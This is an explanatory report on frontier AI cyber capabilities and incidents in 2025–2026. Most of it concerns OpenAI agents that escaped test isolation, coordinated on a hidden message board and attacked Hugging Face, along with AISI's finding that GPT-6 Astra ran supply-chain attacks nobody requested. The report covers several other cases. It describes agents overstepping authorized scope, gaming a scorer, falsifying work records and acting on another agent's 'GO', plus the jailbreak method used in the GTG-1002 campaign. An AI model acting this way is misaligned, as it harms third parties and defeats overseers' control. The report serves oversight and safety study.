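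The published evidence starts with Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model has to build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of those flaws in its training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and used far fewer tokens. During this test, it also found two zero-days (previously unknown flaws) and used them in a chain of exploits. These two flaws are better evidence than the perfect score because nobody had described them before, so Astra could not have memorized them.

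OpenAI's other evidence comes from expert-led assessments. For a hardened browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. On a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user account to full control.

The rating is clearly more than precautionary, though the published evidence doesn't quite match the wording of the threshold. OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system (plus the V8 test), but the definition requires "many" critical systems. The definition also says "without human intervention", while OpenAI's summary says that no person was "guiding each step", which is a weaker condition. OpenAI may have unpublished results that meet the full definition. It had the usual commercial reasons to avoid such a rating, although a reputation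 for having the strongest cyber model probably attracts customers.

Outsiders can check some of this evidence. The maintainers of the affected software can confirm whether the two zero-days are real, since OpenAI says it is disclosing the flaws to them. Rerunning ExploitBench would require unrestricted access to Astra, because the reported scores don't come from the version ordinary users get. The test with 20 flaws is internal to OpenAI, and so is the judgment that the combined evidence meets the Critical threshold. The best outside support came later, from Astra's results on "Zero Energy".

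### An attack nobody asked for

OpenAI also reported that Astra was its "most aligned model to date". To test this, it gave models the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face intrusion in July and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none.

AISI's results suggest the opposite. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, AISI reported on 28 September that in 29.2% of simulated runs, a pre-release version of Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside the scope of the task. (A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on.) GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

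Both results could be right. OpenAI counted attempts, whereas AISI's figure is for completed attacks, and a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts. AISI may also have tested an earlier version than the one OpenAI described. More worryingly, OpenAI may have focused on respect for security restrictions when training Astra, then tested it in situations much like the ones it had in mind during training. Good behavior in those tests might not carry over to a simulation that someone else designed.

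AISI ran the test with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often the public product would do this. The result shows that Astra did not reliably hold back on its own, so safety depends more on the monitors. AISI is also a much more independent evaluator than OpenAI. But its result became public 25 days after the release began, too late for outsiders to use in the debate over whether to release the model.

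### How OpenAI released it anyway

A Critical rating allows release if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI decides whether they do. It decided that they did while, by its own account, a new wave of red-teaming was still under way.

OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, including a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face intrusion. It began releasing Astra on 3 September to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were due to get access within days. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A small group of testers got access to the full cyber abilities first, and OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue.

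Astra's training is the first layer of protection. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell almost fivefold. If each attempt were independent, which real attempts are not, an attacker would still have about a 51% chance of getting at least one request past the model in eight tries. The other layers are classifiers that look for misuse, stricter limits for accounts that OpenAI considers risky, and later checks across conversations.

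A separate monitor checks for unauthorized actions by Astra itself. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may pause a task and ask the user to review it, while in software built on OpenAI's interface, the task stops. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned these checks could interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately wanted. If the interruptions become rarer, outsiders will face the same puzzle as with Anthropic's biology filters.

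### The version OpenAI held back

On 28 September, the day of AISI's report, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorized. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had highlighted GPT-6 Astra's improvement in staying within that scope.

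So a model's conduct can get worse from one version to the next, even when its developer is watching closely. OpenAI found the fault in its own tests and gave up a planned release over it, which is good evidence for the view that the low-stakes window is still open. But the decision was voluntary, and the public heard about it from a newspaper. A company with less money or a closer rival might have decided differently.

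The pause in releases was short. OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, seven weeks after the news about GPT-6.1, and rated both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as Critical in cyber. By December OpenAI had three models rated Critical, though in February it had treated High, the level below, as a new level of danger for a cyber model.

### The December warning about encryption

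A weakness in encryption is harder to fix than a browser flaw, which takes a software update, because the same few mathematical methods protect banking, government networks and private messages. On 2 December 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to resist both ordinary computers and future quantum computers. WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems* reports that the agency did this because leading AI companies had disclosed "recent discoveries" affecting some cryptography in current use.

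Many people wrongly assumed that the warning was about four cryptography papers Anthropic had published two days earlier. Those papers concern lattices, grids of points in many dimensions that underlie two of the new post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. An unreleased Claude model found a method by which a quantum computer could solve some of the problems these standards rely on faster than before, but only at sizes far larger than anyone uses. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment that at real key sizes the method is "dramatically slower" than existing ones.

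The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 outside cryptographers agreed, estimating that breaking today's encryption this way would take a number of quantum operations at least 302 digits long. They also thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack. Anthropic said the result made it somewhat less confident in these standards over the long run.

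A US official told the Wall Street Journal that a different discovery was behind the NSA's warning, but declined to name the companies that had made the disclosures. The Journal's story appears in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's NCSC, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) adds that Whitehouse would not say which algorithms were affected or whether the threat involved quantum computers. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels, so its confirmation is not entirely independent.

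Nobody has publicly established what, if anything, OpenAI disclosed. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff to stop using its AI on problems that might break cryptography, according to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) summarizes reports in the New York Times and Financial Times that the NSA asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research before it issued the public warning. According to these reports, any further work was to be done by a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Neither the NSA nor the companies confirmed or denied this. The reports make it plausible that at least one of the two companies found the weakness, but they don't prove it.

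The secrecy makes it hard to judge how serious the discovery is. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement that recent AI advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and called the discovery "a big deal". Publishing the details would let independent cryptographers check the claim, but it would also give attackers the same information before most organizations had upgraded.

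Anthropic's handling of its papers shows the problems that partly disclosing a finding can cause. Rumors spread for two weeks before publication, including false claims that someone had broken RSA, one of the most widely used encryption methods. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had seen a draft, asked why "random folks like me" had to reassure people. Others mocked the result as insignificant. If the public learns to ignore such announcements, it may also ignore one like the NSA's, which concerned systems people actually use.

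### What new encryption cannot repair

Replacing a weak algorithm protects an organization's future messages from that weakness, but not messages that someone has already copied. The NSA says adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read it later, a practice that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* calls "Harvest Now Decrypt Later".

How much this matters depends on how long the data stay sensitive. A one-time payment code is worthless within minutes, but a diplomatic cable or medical record intercepted in 2026 might still do harm in 2041. If anyone learns to break its encryption before then, upgrades made after the interception won't have protected it. For such data, the irreversible failure is the interception, which in many cases happened years before the AI models existed, and the models affect how soon the harm follows.

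That puts intercepted data outside the low-stakes window, though the likely scale of the harm is uncertain. Whitehouse expected the new threat to remain "the domain of national security" and did not think criminals could exploit it. But according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the American agencies said in a joint statement that they expect these AI capabilities to spread widely over time, including to cybercriminals and hostile states.

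Whitehouse also said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of UK internet traffic, so much of what an eavesdropper copies there today should resist a quantum attack on the older methods. Protecting the rest will take years. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, US civilian agencies must change how their most important systems agree on encryption keys by the end of 2030, change those systems' digital signatures by the end of 2031, and convert their remaining systems by 2035. Changing the keys first makes sense because an attacker who later breaks a key exchange can read old messages, while forging a signature mostly works only while someone still trusts the old method.

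### The same skill in defenders' hands

When a model finds a software flaw, its owner can report the flaw or exploit it. The two zero-days Astra found were reported to the software's maintainers, and a fix will protect everyone who installs it. For software that updates itself, a developer can do a lot of good by giving defenders a strong model a few weeks before others get it.

This research also helps cryptography. Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a computer scientist at MIT, told NPR that people with the best AI models should try to break encryption, because only surviving such attempts would make anyone trust it more (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Anthropic's other three papers did raise confidence in a simpler, slower kind of lattice encryption. In July, an earlier Claude model had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature method that was still only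 a candidate, which is the best time to find a weakness because nobody has to replace anything. If the NSA did ask the companies to pause this research, it was also asking them to do less of this testing, or at least to do it privately.

The defensive benefit is smaller where repairs are slow or impossible. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* notes that the NSA's advisory includes instructions for sorting through equipment that can't be patched, and finding a flaw in such equipment mainly helps the attacker. OpenAI's restrictions also affect defenders, who have to wait for Daybreak Blue or put up with interrupted work, while an attacker needs only one gap in the filters. Well-run companies will probably still benefit overall. Cloudflare responded to the December warning by moving its post-quantum target up to 2027, eight years before the final deadline for American agencies.

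## Real intrusions by AI agents in 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2026, AI agents had broken into several real networks. Unlike simulated networks, these have owners who have to warn customers or call the police. A spy group had directed some of the agents at targets it chose. Others were taking hacking tests at AI companies and attacked outsiders without anyone telling them to.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

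In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group went after roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

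People chose the targets and built the software that ran many copies of Claude at once. They also decided when to move from scouting to attacking, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. Claude did most of the rest, from mapping networks to sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

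Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse this kind of request. The operators got around that by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and splitting the attack into tasks that each looked routine. Anthropic eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it found them and notified victims and authorities.

Banning an account does not remove an intruder already inside a victim's network. Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to other teams, and nobody can take back stolen data. Anthropic gives no start date for the campaign, so outsiders can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

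The account warrants caution because Anthropic is the only source for most of it, names no victims, and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for. It bases the 80% to 90% figure on request volumes and activity patterns but does not show the calculation. The rate of several requests a second shows that software was sending them, but an ordinary script could also do that. Anthropic also describes the attack as largely free of human intervention, but reports that people approved each escalation.

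According to the report, Claude often overstated its findings, claiming to have passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. A company that only wanted to advertise its model's power would probably have left this out. The basic account is believable, but the percentage is a rough estimate from an interested party.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

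In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, on agents that it meant to keep isolated from the internet and from one another. Agents from this test later attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Most of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

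Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of them had never been solved by any of its models. Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving messages for one another in the internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they used flaws in that service to reach the internet. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted jointly with the safety group Redwood Research, counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board. The agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

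The agents had already worked out how to get the correct answers by cheating, but they apparently believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They seem to have hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. METR therefore concluded that they mainly wanted to understand the scorer, whereas OpenAI's technical report puts more weight on a search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they expected, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

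Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it would help the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that stopped because it lacked permission, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to grant permission, posted "GO". A few agents refused to take part.

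### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Agents first left each other messages in the package service on 12 May, during training, and used a flaw in it to reach the internet on 26 May. Around that time, an internal team saw both behaviors. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using this message board, but the people on call advised staff that they did not need to stop the run.

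On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. On 5 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July, the agents had built a new message board and regained internet access.

The attack on Hugging Face ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, when it still did not know whose model was responsible.

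OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity inside its own network. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned the rest when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

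So the victim noticed the attack within about two days. OpenAI noticed eight days after the attack began and 54 days after the agents first gained unauthorized internet access through the package service. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI was already using such monitoring on many training runs at the time, but not on these evaluations.

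### What the agents damaged

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories and collected passwords for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models or datasets that its users download.

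Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen passwords. OpenAI had to rebuild part of its own research network, where agents had also gained administrator control, but reported no effect on its customers' data. The agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. That loss may be permanent, because nobody can recall any copies that others made while the data was public.

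When Hugging Face, the victim, asked leading commercial models to analyze the attack logs, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on its own machines, and reconstructed more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Safeguards against misuse can therefore slow down a repair, a drawback to weigh when developers tighten them.

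### What the outside investigators could check

METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators state that it withheld nothing else important to their conclusions. The agreed questions covered the agents' behavior and reasoning, but not how far the intrusion went, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI responded. The public has to rely on the two companies' accounts of the missed warnings and the damage.

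The evidence was also hard to interpret. The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, most of them very long, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. They didn't catch these agents lying but could not rule that out. At least 96 of the records contained actions that an agent had falsified. The cases they found were small trials, apparently meant to fool the automated scorer and not human readers, but people can't learn much from a failure if agents have falsified the records of it.

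The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and trace an incident to its root cause, including the training that reinforced the behavior, which METR accepts could take weeks or months. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did its own investigation of the training. It found that agents had been rewarded in training for answers they got by tampering with their environment, and that such tampering had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

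### The breaches that came to light afterwards

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that three Claude models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal prototype) had entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and urged other developers to conduct similar reviews.

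The cause was more ordinary than in OpenAI's case. The tests were meant to run in a fictional, isolated environment, but a faulty setup left the models connected to the real internet. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) dates the incidents to between April and July, so the earliest may have gone unnoticed for about three months. *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) reports that two of the three victims had not noticed either, so they could not start repairs until Anthropic looked for the problem and told them.

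AISI had its own incident in the same month. According to its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), agents made 122 attempts at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. During these attempts, they took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organizations. The actions occurred in 10 of the 122 attempts, or about one in twelve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

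Unlike OpenAI, AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose. It had also disabled some of the models' safeguards and, as Out-Law notes, had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and, according to Cyber Daily, began investigating within an hour. The actions all failed, and AISI knows of no harm, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the behavior was more severe than AISI had expected.

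| Incident | Who noticed first | Time until they noticed | Time from then to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic | Unknown | About two months |
| Hugging Face | The victim | About two days | Three days |
| Anthropic's test breaches | One victim at most, then Anthropic in its review | Up to about three months for Anthropic | At most nine days after Anthropic began its review |
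| AISI's test runs | AISI | Up to three days | Seven days |

### Cheap failures or failed containment

One reason for calm is that no one is known to have suffered lasting harm in the July incidents, apart from the possible spread of some test data. Hugging Face recovered within days. A failure at one company also led a competitor to search 141,006 records and publish what it found, which is how companies should learn from small failures. For security fixes, the SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends long-standing practices, such as isolating anything that runs untrusted code and using passwords that expire quickly.

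The Hugging Face intrusion seems unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, though some commentators wondered whether the incidents were. Hugging Face disclosed it five days before OpenAI did, and had already reported it to the police without knowing who the attacker was.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software from its public products reduced its models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold, which suggests that the products are much safer than its test setup. But such a reduction offers less protection when thousands of agents run at once and share what they find. As a crude illustration, a hundredfold drop would have reduced 700 attackers to seven, and it took only one agent to find the first working Hugging Face passwords and pass them to all the others. GTG-1002 also used an ordinary commercial product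 with its safeguards on.

The harm was small mainly because the agents' goal did not require them to do more damage. Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". By 12 July, the agents had enough control to change parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure. If their goal had required destroying data or corrupting the models that other companies download, only Hugging Face could have stopped them, because OpenAI's containment had already failed.

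A rehearsal also requires someone to learn from the early, low-stakes failures. The messages in May harmed nobody, and OpenAI staff saw some of them. The alert in June and the crash in July were still internal problems. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signals, but the people responsible for handling incidents did not understand what the message board meant. The full response began only after agents had broken into another company. That is a bad sign for any plan that relies on learning from several years of small accidents, because an organization can fail to learn from them.

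Speed of attribution also matters. For five days, the public knew that an autonomous system had attacked an important AI platform, but not who was responsible. Once OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive said he saw no malicious intent, as reported in The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Schneier expects that the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Five days would be enough time for a rival government to assume that the attack was deliberate.

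On balance, the July incidents suggest that the low-stakes window was still open for accidents of this kind, since people contained and repaired most of the harm. They also show that developers could not rely on isolation to keep the window open. A break-in by spies is harder to classify because, although Anthropic could close accounts and warn victims, some of the harm was beyond repair by the time it found the campaign.

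### What changed, and whether it held

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July and had stopped all work with the research model responsible by 25 July. In August, it spent two weeks with reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behavior, paused for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its report on 26 August, while staff checked the new safeguards on smaller runs. OpenAI described the cost and delay as significant.

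Anthropic also stopped some training. According to its post of 31 August, it paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. This is narrower than the temporary halt in AI training described in the OECD's summary. Both companies chose to pause and decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, so the pauses mainly show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks.

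OpenAI's permanent changes may matter more. It now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. If responders can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Staff would now need evidence that a suspicious run was harmless to let it continue, whereas in June they could let one continue because they saw no need to stop it. Half an hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to spread through Hugging Face, but OpenAI eventually aims to make shutdown fully automatic.

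AISI's agents began acting against real targets four days after OpenAI publicly reported that agents under test could do this. It was the first indication of whether others had learned from OpenAI's experience. Four days is very little time to redesign a test, but turning off internet access takes less time, and AISI did so for its later "Zero Energy" range.

The evidence from OpenAI's models since then is mixed. GPT-6 Astra did not attack the surrounding systems when OpenAI gave it the hardest tasks from the July evaluation. But in AISI's simulations, which OpenAI did not design, Astra still carried out attacks nobody had requested. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. The behavior therefore persisted into late September, although this time OpenAI caught it in its own tests before the planned release.

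## Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

While OpenAI and Anthropic were repairing their test environments in the summer of 2026, both were also using their existing models to help build the next ones. Anthropic says it has a separate threshold for automated AI research partly because such research could speed up AI progress and make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly.

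About seven months passed between OpenAI's first High and first Critical ratings in cyber. If AI progress were twice as fast, a similar step would take three and a half months, but the people who have to respond would be no faster. For example, if laboratory trials in biology ran twice a year, as METR proposes, AI would advance twice as far between trials.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its planned share offering that it had met this threshold. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based its decision on what it expected from future models.

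### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold covers research in any field where sudden progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic tests its models only on AI research, where they are probably strongest. They would meet the threshold if they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

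The other route depends on the pace of progress. Anthropic must observe or expect AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest that Anthropic has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling caused only by extra staff or computing power would not count. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

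A company full of human researchers could meet the threshold this way if its AI tools sped up the work enough. But doubling the researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the pace of progress. If half of a project's time goes to human work and half to experiments on a fixed supply of computers, even making the human work instantaneous would only double the project's speed. The policy could be read as referring to either productivity or progress until April 2026, when Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities.

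In February 2026, under an older version of the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a lower threshold called AI R&D-4. It acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

### What doubling means in numbers

In an example in Anthropic's policy, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, which gives a ninefold "effective scaleup". A company progressing at twice that rate would make two years of progress in one, so its scaleup for the year would be 81-fold (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold.

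Benchmark indexes usually measure progress in points, which makes the test look simpler. If a company's models used to gain 10 points a year, for example, doubling the rate would mean gaining 20. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that benchmark progress had reached 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), which would be 19 points a year in this example (15 to 28).

These figures alone do not show whether the company was a quarter short of the required pace or 40% above it. If the index tracks effective scaleup exactly, the estimate would convert to a scaleup of about 65-fold, with an interval from 27-fold to 470-fold. The 81-fold threshold is well inside that range. Data from more models would narrow the interval, but the company has not built those models yet.

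Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though METR considered this number very uncertain. A pace of 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72. On that estimate, the pace without AI would have been about 1.18 times the old rate, so AI raised it by a factor of only about 1.6.

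By this measure, Anthropic had nearly doubled its past pace but was well short of doubling the pace it would have had without AI. The policy requires both. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate to meet both requirements. That is within the range of 1.3 to 3 that would not have surprised METR. The 2.7 figure is rough because the calculation treats the causes as separate, although better AI also makes extra staff and computers more useful.

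### How Anthropic's position changed

The documents appeared over three months:

| Date in 2026 | Document | What it contained about acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public Risk Report | Signs of acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
| 26 October | Share-offering filing | A warning that Anthropic might notice an acceleration only afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment to the filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
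| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Crossing by 15 July plausible, though most of the researchers leaned against it |
| 5 November | METR's broader assessment | Benchmark progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | Second amendment to the filing | Threshold met, based on expectations |

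The August report covered the period to 15 July. METR had access to an unredacted version and calculated from its figures an acceleration of 1.97. That is less than 2, so Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed how close the figure was to 2. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

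Even a figure of 1.97 did not settle whether Anthropic had met the threshold, because the cause of the speedup was in doubt. In the August report, Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speedup, though it believed its models had since been a key factor in keeping progress fast. METR also thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by 15 July.

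Some people at METR took a stronger view of the later evidence. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Her view doesn't necessarily conflict with the review, which described the situation in mid-July, while the later assessment ran to the end of October.

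The statements of 9 and 10 November are also compatible, as Zinner explains. In the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic assessed one model, which it did not think was close to replacing its research staff. In the filing, it assessed the company's rate of progress, including models it had yet to build. The policy explicitly allows Anthropic to make a determination based on what it expects.

Nobody outside Anthropic can check the expectation, because Anthropic did not specify in the filing which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. If its pace in 2027 turned out to be 1.8 times the old rate, outsiders would not know whether the forecast was wrong or was about a later period.

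Anthropic's motives don't settle the question either. A company that sells shares has legal reasons to disclose its risks, which may explain why the determination appeared in a filing, while Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. But the disclosure could both warn of a safety risk and attract investors. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* describes "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves its own successors, as the core of the business plan in the original filing. Anthropic argued in that filing that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't close the loop.

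### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration. Anthropic turned down a few of their data requests.

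The unreleased models made a large difference. Anthropic disclosed the first of them, Model 2, in August. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026) described it as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company had no plans to release it but was not slowing development broadly. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

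The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a released model, reported an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included the newer models. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at the public models could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and that its pace did not lastingly change. Outsiders who follow public releases could therefore miss an acceleration like this for months.

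METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. By that measure, Anthropic made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before it (quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI's contribution to research. Other possible causes remain, such as more researchers, better data or ideas that owed little to AI.

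Anthropic's employees gave much higher numbers. In informal Slack polls, those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort, and because speeding up an employee does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

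Other self-reports show a similar gap between speed and results. In a survey by METR (2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. People may overestimate both their speed and the value of their work.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions, but it can also mislead. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that this implies coding agents more than doubled a researcher's total output. He assumes that each new line is as useful and concise as the old code, which is generous when AI writes so much of it. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusions. Even if he is right, doubling each researcher's output may not double the rate at which models improve.

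### The evidence Anthropic removed

In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could not share the forecasts for future models, although Anthropic based its determination, made five days later, on that kind of evidence.

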